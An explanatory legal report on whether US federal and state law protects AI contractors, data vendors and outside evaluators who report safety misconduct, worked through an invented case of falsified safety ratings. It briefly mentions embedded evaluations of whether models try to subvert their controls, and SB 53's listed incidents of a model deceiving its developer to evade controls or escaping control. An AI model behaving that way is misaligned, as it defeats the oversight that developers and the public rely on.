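# Whistleblower protection for contractors and data vendors in AI development

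## Who works on AI outside the developer's payroll, and what whistleblower law does

A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger that they learned about through their work. Whistleblower protection laws forbid retaliation against them, which can include dismissal, a lost contract, blacklisting or a lawsuit. Legislatures have mostly written these laws for employees. The US Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) treats whistleblowers as generally being employees who report on their employers.

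People outside the developer's payroll do much of the work behind AI models. Freelancers write sample questions and ideal answers. Data vendors supply developers with labelled data, ratings of model outputs or content review. They have their own staff do tasks such as scoring a chatbot's replies, or pass the work on to firms abroad. Outside evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities. Any of these people may come across a safety problem before a regulator does. Whether they can report it without losing their livelihood depends on their contract and, often, on the country they live in.

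### The four questions

*Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, compares the federal whistleblower laws. The most important differences are in whom each law protects, what that person may report, who may receive the report, and what remedy follows if someone retaliates. Lawyers call the people a law protects "covered persons," and they call a report a "protected disclosure" if its subject and recipient both meet the law's conditions. A whistleblower's case can fail on any one of these four points.

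Most federal whistleblower laws protect only employees, though some also cover applicants, interns and volunteers. The tech industry has no whistleblower statute of its own. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call the treatment of contractors a central question for AI. They write that wider coverage may bring more accountability, but that developers may then have to build reporting channels for people they do not employ. That burden seems modest, since a company that can send rating instructions to thousands of contractors can presumably also send them the address of a reporting line. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, supports wide coverage, arguing that outside testers are well placed to notice new risks.

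The subject of a whistleblower's report matters most when the danger it describes is not yet illegal. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies, covers reports that someone broke a law or regulation. Illinois also protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. A worker who learns that a model gives good advice on building bombs, and that the developer plans to release it anyway, has a clear case under the Illinois wording but perhaps none under California's.

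*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between reports to the employer, to a government body and to the public, usually through the press. Some laws protect only reports to particular officials, while others also protect public disclosures. For people outside the developer's payroll, "the employer" is ambiguous. A data vendor's employee who goes to their own manager has told the vendor but not the vendor's customer, which is the company whose conduct worries them.

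The usual remedy for retaliation is a lawsuit or agency complaint, which can lead to money or reinstatement. Filing deadlines range from 30 days under one federal law to three years under another, and the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief. These remedies suit salaried jobs but fit piecework badly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that the median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A full year's back pay at that rate would probably not cover the cost of a contested lawsuit unless the law also awarded legal fees.

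Retaliation is also harder for contractors to prove. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), followed a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work from the data company Mercor. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. Nobody had retaliated against her, but where work routinely disappears like this, a worker who has made a report can hardly show that the report was the reason.

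An anti-retaliation law tries to put whistleblowers back where they were before the retaliation, while a law with a bounty, usually a share of the penalty the government collects, can leave them better off whether or not anyone retaliated. Qui tam laws let a private person sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. A legislature can enact either protection or payment without the other. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, both forbids retaliation and pays people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts the awards at more than $2.2 billion since the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme began in 2012. The programme rewards reports of financial misconduct, so an AI safety report would earn an award only if it also exposed something like a lie to investors.

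### Five working relationships

The chain between a developer and the people who work on its models can be long, and whistleblower protection depends on who has a contract with whom. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the research group SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies for data work. Amazon alone appears to use 18. The true total is likely higher, because Silva worked from public sources and several of the companies refuse to name their suppliers.

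A direct freelancer is self-employed and sells work to the developer as an independent contractor rather than an employee. A developer might hire a chemist this way to write difficult test questions, or to try to get a model to give answers it is supposed to refuse. The chemist sees the model's answers and can tell whether they would work. If the developer ignores a dangerous answer, the chemist may be the only person outside the company who knows.

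Many self-employed raters, though, contract with a platform and never deal with the developer. Scale AI told SOMO that the people on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who choose their hours and are paid by the task.

Agency workers are paid by a staffing agency but take daily instructions from the developer, often in its offices and on its computer systems. They do much the same work as the developer's own employees. They can see security lapses, such as careless handling of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), and what happens to test results after they come in.

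Data vendors such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama hire people to label data and rate outputs for several clients. A vendor's quality reviewer, who may look over thousands of ratings, can notice patterns that no single rater could, such as a sudden change in the guidelines or a batch of images that nobody should possess. Silva found that one client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, which gives vendors a strong reason to keep clients happy. A developer could therefore retaliate for a report by moving its contract to another vendor, without acting against the worker directly.

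Overseas subcontractors' workers are further down the chain. Most of the 30 suppliers have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the labour takes place in poorer countries, along what Aapti Institute and GIZ (2026) call complex, transnational supply chains. These workers handle violent images, abusive text and a model's worst answers. They can see illegal content and improper instructions at first hand, but they may not know whose model they are working on. Such secrecy also occurs outside poorer countries and subcontractors. Katya's managers at Mercor, for example, referred only to "the client". A worker who doesn't know the client's identity can describe misconduct exactly and still be unable to name the company responsible.

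Outside evaluators are few, but they can see a great deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave company equipment and workspace to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations working inside that company, including Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

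Developers let outside evaluators in because the public cannot see the same material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still share their broadest conclusions about risk. Nothing suggests misconduct in that case, but if a developer did conceal a bad test result, an evaluator with this kind of access would be the outsider most likely to notice.

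### How many people this is

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who work on AI outside the developer's payroll. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) repeats a World Bank figure of 435 million platform workers. That figure is the top of a range from Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023), who estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, and it includes people who do such work only on the side. The category also spans freelancing and micro-tasks, as the sociologist Casilli notes in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023), so it includes online translators as well as people who rate chatbots.

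Most figures on AI data work come from the companies themselves. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to an article excerpted by the research site beSpacific. Amazon advertises over 500,000 independent contractors on Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks. Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, written for the payroll company Deel, counts more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations by the end of 2025. Mercor's weekly figure is probably the most informative of these because it counts people working rather than people signed up, but it covers only one firm. Casilli, in *New Report by AFP*, reproduces the news agency's estimate of "millions" of people worldwide, which is plausible and about as precise as the evidence allows.

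### An invented example

In this invented case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) in California is a few weeks from releasing a model. Human raters scoring its answers to dangerous requests rate 9 per cent as unsafe. A manager at the developer sends an order to mark most of these answers as safe, although the written guidelines plainly class them as unsafe. The figure drops to 1 per cent, which the developer publishes in its safety report with a statement that raters followed the guidelines. Nobody has been harmed yet, but five people notice something wrong.

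| Person | Contract | What this person knows |
|---|---|---|
| The freelancer, a chemist in California | Independent contractor of the developer | Got the order directly from the manager; can tell that some of the "safe" answers would work as recipes for poison |
| The agency worker, in the developer's California office | Employee of a staffing agency | Compiled the scores and saw both figures |
| The vendor's employee, in Texas | Employee of a US data vendor | Had to return honest "unsafe" ratings to the raters as errors |
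| The subcontractor's worker, in Nairobi | Employee of a Kenyan firm that the vendor pays | Changed ratings on instruction; knows the developer only as "the client" and has never heard of the safety report |
| The evaluator, in California | Employee of a nonprofit that has an access agreement with the developer | Ran separate tests, found about 9 per cent unsafe, and cannot square that with the published figure |

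None of the five knows everything that happened. The worker in Nairobi knows about the order but not the false report, while the evaluator has good evidence that the report is false but doesn't know why. This matters because protection under many laws depends on what the whistleblower reasonably believed, and a person can only form a belief about the part they saw.

Bullock and Arnold discuss a similar hypothetical, in which a company finds that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks and misrepresents the test results in public. Writing in mid-2025, they judged it "highly uncertain" whether the company had broken any law, and doubted that an employee who reported it in confidence to the government would have any recourse if fired. California has since passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, but its whistleblower provisions leave out freelancers and temporary staff, as San Francisco Public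 Press reported. The five people here must therefore show that the law covers them before they reach the question Bullock and Arnold's employee faced, which was whether the subject of the report qualified.

### Safety reports and labour complaints

The order to change the ratings is safety-relevant misconduct, as are concealed test results, security lapses and the use of illegal training material. Most public complaints from data workers, though, are about low pay, unpaid waiting time, sudden loss of work and the psychological toll of disturbing content. These grievances are also serious, but they fall under different laws and go to different officials.

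Labour law for this workforce is recent and patchy. Kenya has no law regulating data-annotation work, according to the AFP report that Casilli reproduces. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work, by 406 votes to 8. It covers online data labelling and content moderation. Human Rights Watch lists its subjects as pay, safety and health, social security, management by algorithm, and the correct classification of workers. That list does not include danger to the public from the product the workers help to build, so a country could implement everything on it and still leave the worker in Nairobi unprotected for reporting the false ratings.

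In practice, the two kinds of complaint overlap. A rater who protests that two minutes is too short to check a medical answer is both complaining about working conditions and reporting a weakness in the safety data. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey's sponsors conclude that such conditions make AI systems riskier. That is a reasonable inference, but the survey asked workers how they felt about their time and training and did not measure how many ratings were wrong.

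Disturbing material can also give rise to both labour complaints and reports of crime. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told AFP about days spent looking at dead bodies and crime scenes with no mental health support, which is a labour complaint. If the images had shown child sexual abuse, which Bommasani and colleagues name as a safety concern in training data, the same worker would also have had a crime to report. Confidentiality terms can stop workers from raising either complaint. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers document their own jobs, asked for the new treaty to limit non-disclosure agreements that stop people from communicating about their work or organising.

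Suppose the vendor docks its Texas employee's pay for refusing to send back the honest ratings. She could tell a labour office about the missing wages, which would be a wage complaint, or tell a safety regulator why the vendor withheld them, which would be a safety report. Her protection may depend on which she reports, even though the facts are the same.

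## General US statutes and court rulings on contractors

Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private companies. Instead, it has added anti-retaliation clauses to individual statutes, often after a scandal, and each clause has its own wording on whom it protects. Several use the word "contractor", sometimes for someone who must not retaliate and sometimes for someone the law protects, so whether a freelancer has a good case can depend on which meaning applies.

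### Fraud on investors

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, applies mainly to public companies. It forbids these companies, and any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of theirs, from retaliating against "an employee" who reports suspected fraud on shareholders or certain related offences. The employee may report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The section does not specify whose employee the person must be.

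The Supreme Court considered that gap in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds counted as public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson, a finance director, had objected to accounting methods that she believed overstated the funds' expenses, and claimed that her employer's later treatment of her forced her out. Zang, a portfolio manager, claimed that his employer fired him for pointing out errors in a draft filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The firms argued that section 806 protected only a public company's own employees, which would have left nobody who worked on these funds protected.

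The Court ruled for Lawson and Zang by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that a law barring a contractor from firing "an employee" most naturally refers to the contractor's own employee, since contractors rarely have the power to fire anyone else's. On Fidelity's reading, the ban would apply to contractors only in unusual cases, such as when a company brings in a consultant to carry out layoffs. She also noted that an employer is best placed to provide the section's main remedies, reinstatement and back pay, and that Congress had been responding to the Enron scandal, in which the company's outside accountants at Arthur Andersen met retaliation for raising concerns about Enron. Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result but relied on the text alone.

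In dissent, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kennedy and Alito, found the text ambiguous and gave more weight to its headings, which refer to employees of publicly traded companies. She worried mainly that the majority's reading was too broad. Section 806 restrains a public company's employees as well as its contractors, so that reading seemed to let a babysitter sue a parent who works at Walmart if the parent stopped hiring the babysitter after hearing that the family's teenage son might have taken part in an internet fraud. The majority saw little evidence that such suits would follow. It did not decide the law's outer limits, but suggested that a contractor's duty might cover only its work for the public company.

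Within months, a federal district court in Pennsylvania read *Lawson* narrowly in *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014). Gibney worked for a private research firm and had complained that it was overbilling a client, the drug company Merck. The court dismissed the case because it read *Lawson* as covering fraud by a public company, or by a contractor acting for one, but not a contractor's fraud against its own client. The ruling does not bind other district courts, but the distinction matters for data vendors. An employee who reports that a vendor sold a developer careless ratings is describing fraud against the vendor's own client, as Gibney did, while one who reports that the developer hid bad ratings from its shareholders is much closer to *Lawson*.

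*Lawson* also did not extend protection to people who are themselves contractors. Where a federal statute leaves "employee" undefined, courts usually apply the common-law test from *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), which depends mainly on how much control the hiring party has over how the work is done. Freelancers who set their own hours and methods often fail this test. As a result, section 806 can protect a vendor's most junior employee, who has no contact with the developer, but not a freelance expert who deals with the developer every day. Agency workers have a better argument for coverage, because the Labor Department's rules on these claims extend "employee" to anyone whose employment a covered company could affect.

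Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives a worker only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the adverse decision. That should help data workers, whose projects end for many reasons, though they still need some evidence linking the report to the loss of work.

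The Dodd-Frank Act's retaliation clause offers more money, including double back pay, and lets the worker go straight to court. But a worker who raises a concern internally first, as most companies ask, has no Dodd-Frank claim if the company fires them before they contact the SEC. The Supreme Court established this in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC, but he relied on an SEC rule that said internal reports were enough. The Court rejected that rule without dissent, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission".

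The statute's definition of a whistleblower begins with "any individual", so a freelancer can earn an award for a tip. But its ban on retaliation applies to an "employer" and concerns the terms and conditions of employment. A freelancer could therefore be paid by the government for information and still have no claim against the developer that dropped them for providing it.

### Fraud on the government

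Freelancers have stronger protection under the False Claims Act, a qui tam law that penalises people who defraud the federal government. The Act's retaliation clause protects any "employee, contractor, or agent". Congress added "contractor, or agent" in 2009, after courts had rejected claims by independent contractors. The remedies include double back pay and legal fees, and the worker has three years to sue. The 2009 amendment also deleted the phrase "by his or her employer" from the description of the retaliation. A vendor's employee could therefore argue that she can sue a developer that had her taken off a project, although courts have been reluctant to read the deletion very broadly.

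The False Claims Act protects a worker from retaliation only if the worker was trying to stop a false claim for government money. A dangerous model is not in itself a false claim, but it could lead to one if the developer used false test results to sell the model to a federal agency. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a misstatement counts only if it is material to the government's decision to pay, so the case would be considerably weaker if the agency kept paying after learning the true results. A worker suing over retaliation does not have to prove the fraud, but generally needs a reasonable belief that it happened.

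For people who work from project to project, the worst consequence of reporting is often losing the next job, and courts have offered less protection against this. In *Vander Boegh v. EnergySolutions* (2014), a landfill manager at a federal uranium plant in Kentucky had reported environmental violations, and a new contractor that took over the work hired someone else. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the False Claims Act does not protect job applicants. The same court later ruled, in *United States ex rel. Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021), that the Act's retaliation clause bars employers from blacklisting former employees, but the Tenth Circuit had decided in 2018 that the clause covers only retaliation during employment. A rater whose project has finished could therefore win or lose on the same facts depending on where they sue.

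### People who work for federal contractors

Two further statutes come closest to fitting an AI supply chain because Congress wrote them for outsourced work. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code covers contracts and grants from civilian agencies, and section 4701 of title 10 covers those from the Defense Department and NASA. Section 4712 protects "an employee of a contractor, subcontractor, grantee, subgrantee, or personal services contractor". (A personal services contractor works under a contract with an agency but in much the same way as its staff.) Section 4712 therefore covers employees further down the supply chain without a ruling like *Lawson*.

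These statutes cover danger as well as lawbreaking. According to a fact sheet from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a worker may report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, gross waste of federal money, an abuse of authority or a breach of law related to a contract, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Only the last has no stated link to federal money or a federal contract. An employee of a federal contractor who reported that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent would not have to identify a law the developer had broken or, on the plain wording, show that the danger arose from work the government had ordered.

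The permitted recipients of the report include members of Congress, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside federal agencies), the Government Accountability Office, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, and a court or grand jury, but not journalists. A worker may also report to anyone at "the contractor or subcontractor" whose job is to investigate misconduct. That wording seems to let a vendor's employee report directly to the developer if the developer holds the federal contract and the vendor is its subcontractor.

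The hardest question may be whether a data vendor is a subcontractor. Federal purchasing rules have long described a subcontract as an agreement to supply goods or services for the performance of a prime contract. If a vendor rates answers for a general-purpose model that the developer then sells to an agency and millions of other customers, it is arguable whether the vendor is helping to perform the agency's contract or just helping to build a product. A vendor that rates answers for a version made specially for the agency is much more clearly helping to perform the contract.

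A worker who meets these conditions must first complain to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract, within three years of the retaliation. Unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege anything the law forbids or repeats an earlier one, the inspector general has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to grant or refuse relief. If the agency refuses or misses the deadline, the worker has two years to sue in federal court and may ask for a jury. If the agency orders the contractor to provide relief, the contractor has 60 days to challenge the order in an appeals court. The worker benefits from the same burden of proof as a federal employee. But the inspector general and the agency head together have 210 days, or about seven months, to act, which is a long wait for a rater whose projects last a few weeks.

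Existing law has other weaknesses. The sections mostly do not cover freelancers, who are contractors rather than employees of contractors. A contractor may also retaliate against a worker if a federal official gives it a binding order to do so and has the authority to give that order. Workers cannot waive their "rights and remedies" by agreement, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) that an employer can still enforce an arbitration clause. Robertson, who said a Department of Veterans Affairs contractor had fired him for reporting misconduct, had to take his claim to a private arbitrator instead of a jury.

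A recent executive order may make it harder in practice for contractors' employees to use one of the protected channels, disclosure to Congress. Will (2026) reports in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* that the November order directs agencies to consider ending the contracts of companies that fail to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information, or that ignore White House instructions on what to withhold. Agencies may also bar such companies from future work. The order is aimed at companies and cannot repeal an employee's statutory right to contact Congress, but a contractor that might lose its federal business has an obvious reason to discourage its staff from talking to congressional investigators.

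### The contractor bill in Congress

Congress has come close to fixing several of these weaknesses. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, by unanimous consent on 21 May 2026, and the House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July. According to the Congressional Record (2026), Eric Burlison of Missouri, who moved the House bill, cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. Neither Burlison nor Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, who also spoke in favour, said how many people had stayed silent.

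Both texts replace "employee" with "protected individual", a term that includes contractors and subcontractors themselves as well as their current and former employees. A freelancer who qualified as a federal subcontractor would therefore gain protection. Both also protect someone who refuses an order that would require them to break a law related to a contract, so a worker would no longer have to report something first to be protected. They deny federal officials the authority to request a reprisal and let the agency head propose discipline for those who do. Finally, they protect the worker's choice of forum and would undo *Robertson* by ruling out arbitration clauses signed before the dispute.

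Neither text requires a reported danger to relate to a federal contract. Burlison's summary on the House floor described the danger as one "related to a contract or grant", but the bill puts "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" in a separate clause, and a court would normally follow the text over the speech. The phrase about danger is probably the most valuable one in the two sections for AI, and both chambers left it intact.

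The Senate and House bills differ mainly on the intelligence agencies. The Senate text, which Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, deletes the subsections that exempt the intelligence community and adds its agencies to the definition of a protected individual. The House text does neither, so it leaves intelligence contractors out, as FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reported. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) incorrectly described both bills as ending the exemption. Anyone who tested or labelled data for a model built for an intelligence agency would benefit only from the Senate bill. Under the House bill, they would have to rely on the separate and more restrictive laws for intelligence work.

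The House returned to the subject on 30 November, this time debating the Senate's bill. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), after the chair declared that the ayes had it, Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin, who had moved the bill, objected that too few members were present, which postponed the vote. The objection need not signal opposition, since members also use it to get a recorded vote on bills they support. Burlison had done so in July with a bill on federal cost overruns, minutes before moving the whistleblower bill.

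The House then scheduled the vote for 1 December. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) lists S. 4631 "as amended", so if the House passes the bill, the Senate would have to accept the changes before it could go to the president. The exemption for intelligence work is the most likely point of dispute.

### California and New York

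State law matters more than usual here because it does not depend on shareholders or federal money. California's main provision, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects "an employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a breach of the law. They may report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate, even if the recipient already knows the information. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court protected a bartender who had complained about unpaid wages to the nightclub owner who owed them. A complaint to the manager who ordered a cover-up can therefore be a protected disclosure.

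LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out two ways in which this law is narrower than New York's. The law excludes independent contractors, whom developers often use to test their models, and it does not protect workers who report dangers that break no law. The maximum state fine is also small, at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A worker's lawsuit for damages is a more realistic deterrent.

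New York Labor Law section 740 defines "employee" much more broadly. Since amendments took effect in 2022, the definition has included former employees and "natural persons employed as independent contractors" who carry out work to further the employer's business and are not themselves employers. The law protects reports of activity that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The worker must normally try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious or the supervisor already knows and will not act.

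California partly makes up for its narrower wording with a broad test of who counts as an employee. The state's Supreme Court adopted the test in *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about delivery drivers whom a courier company had reclassified as contractors. The legislature then wrote it into section 2775 of the Labor Code, which also contains the whistleblower provision. Under this "ABC test", a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves all of the following:

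- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Part B is the difficult one for an AI developer to satisfy. The court in *Dynamex* contrasted a plumber who repairs a leak in a shop with a seamstress who sews dresses at home from cloth and patterns that a clothing manufacturer supplies. The plumber's work is outside the shop's usual business, while the seamstress's work is part of the manufacturer's usual business. Someone who writes training examples or tests answers for a company that makes language models looks much more like the seamstress.

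LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. That seems too cautious, since a company that fails part B of the ABC test loses no matter how few hours the person works. The bigger obstacle is the list of exceptions. Freelance writers, editors and translators can fall outside the test if their contracts meet certain conditions, and section 2782 has an exception for "data aggregators", organisations that gather feedback on things such as products, services and ideas. A developer collecting ratings of its chatbot could plausibly claim to be one. It would have to show, among other things, that raters earn at least the equivalent of the minimum wage, can turn down requests without penalty and are free from control over the content of their feedback. Where an exception applies, courts use an older test that gives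 most weight to the company's control over the work.

A freelancer whose contract wrongly says "independent contractor" can have whistleblower protection without knowing it. But the freelancer has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled on that classification.

### The five people in the example

These laws are most likely to apply if the developer in the invented example is a public company and used the false 1 per cent figure to sell its model to a civilian federal agency. The table is based on those assumptions and shows the likely legal position of each person who reports what they know to a suitable authority and then faces retaliation.

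| Person | Sarbanes-Oxley 806 | False Claims Act | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance chemist, California | No, unless a court finds the chemist is really an employee | Yes, as a "contractor" | No; possibly under the bill in Congress | Yes, if the ABC test applies and makes the chemist an employee |
| Agency worker, California | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the agency is a subcontractor | Yes |
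| Vendor's employee, Texas | Probably, under *Lawson* | Yes | Yes, if the vendor is a subcontractor | Very little |
| Subcontractor's worker, Nairobi | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Evaluator, California | Unclear | Possibly | Only if the nonprofit has a federal contract or grant | Yes, against the nonprofit |

Every "yes" under the False Claims Act assumes that the person knew about the sale to the agency, but the chemist might well not have known. A chemist who was unaware of the sale and complained only that the model was dangerous would have trouble showing an effort to stop a fraud on the government. Dodd-Frank could give the employees in the table a further claim, but only if they told the SEC about the misleading figure before the retaliation began and had reason to think it had misled investors.

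The chemist's best chance of establishing a right to report the misconduct may be California's employment test. The manager's order to mark dangerous answers as safe shows that the developer controls the content of the ratings. This control counts against the developer under part A of the test and undermines any claim to the exception for data aggregators.

The agency worker is in the strongest position of the five. She is clearly someone's employee, and she saw both figures. She also has a breach of the law to report, because California's SB 53 now bans large frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Her difficulty is deciding whom to sue. If the developer asked the agency to send someone else, the agency could say it was obeying its client, and the developer could say it never employed her. A court can treat both as her employers if both controlled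 her working conditions, and the developer's daily instructions would be evidence that it did.

The vendor's employee in Texas has little protection beyond federal law. Section 1102.5 covers employment under California law, and Texas has no comparable statute for private companies. The Texas Supreme Court's ruling in *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985) lets workers sue employers who fire them for refusing to commit a crime. However, the refusal must be the only reason for the dismissal, and marking an honest rating as an error is probably not a crime in itself. The bill in Congress would help her more because it would protect refusals and keep her out of arbitration. She would still have to show that the vendor was a federal subcontractor and that the order would have made her break a law related to the contract.

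US law may not apply to the worker in Nairobi at all, and even if it does, the worker may know too little to use it. Someone who has never heard of the safety report, the shareholders or the federal agency can hardly have a reasonable belief that the developer defrauded the shareholders or the agency. Reporting that the order created a danger to public safety would require less background knowledge, but to use section 4712 the worker would still have to connect an unnamed "client" to a federal contract.

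The evaluator is employed by the nonprofit, which is not in the developer's supply chain. An access agreement may not make the nonprofit a "contractor" in the sense used in *Lawson*, especially if the developer pays it nothing. California law is clearer. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeals court held that section 1102.5 can protect reports of wrongdoing by third parties as well as by the employer. The nonprofit therefore could not lawfully fire the evaluator for telling the state's attorney general that the developer's safety report looked false. But the developer is probably the one with a motive to retaliate. It could end the nonprofit's access to its models, and section 1102.5 gives the nonprofit no claim for that.

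## AI-specific statutes and bills: who may report

General whistleblower laws protect people in AI only when their report involves shareholders, government money or something already illegal. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and Washington have also drafted AI-specific protections. These usually cover more kinds of reports than the general laws do, but they differ on whether they cover contractors.

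### How California dropped contractors

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety protocols and hire outside auditors. Under its whistleblower provisions, reports of noncompliance would have gone to the state Labor Commissioner and the Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, partly on its recommendations.

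In July 2025 the draft of SB 53 covered contractors as well as employees and had a separate clause for suppliers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. Under this clause, a large developer could not use a contract or policy to stop suppliers that helped it assess or manage catastrophic risk, or those suppliers' employees, from reporting such a risk. They could report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The clause would have covered evaluation organisations, and probably also data vendors whose raters score answers to dangerous requests.

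The supplier clause banned only gagging, while the clause for the developer's own workers also banned retaliation. If an evaluator had told the Attorney General that a published test result was false, the developer could have ended the evaluator's access without violating this part of the bill.

Amendments to SB 53 on 5 September removed contractors from the definition of a covered employee. The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill no longer protects third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 had also been dropped. The July draft would have made developers publish any limits on what outside assessors could tell the public or officials, but the later text requires them to disclose only how far third parties were involved.

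The committee attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns but did not say who had wanted contractors removed. It also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, since the amendments had been published only the week before the hearing. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

### Who may report under SB 53

SB 53 gives employees two levels of protection. Any employee whose job is under California law may report a breach of SB 53, because the state's general whistleblower statute covers reports of lawbreaking. Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. This is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

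- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but a court could limit coverage to part of a developer's safety team. It suggests that information security staff might also qualify, since they guard the weights. The argument for including security staff is now somewhat harder to make, because the definition LawAI quotes includes loss of property from stolen weights, but the September text requires death or bodily injury.

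The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that a danger to 49 people would not be enough, whereas New York's general law can cover a serious danger to one person.

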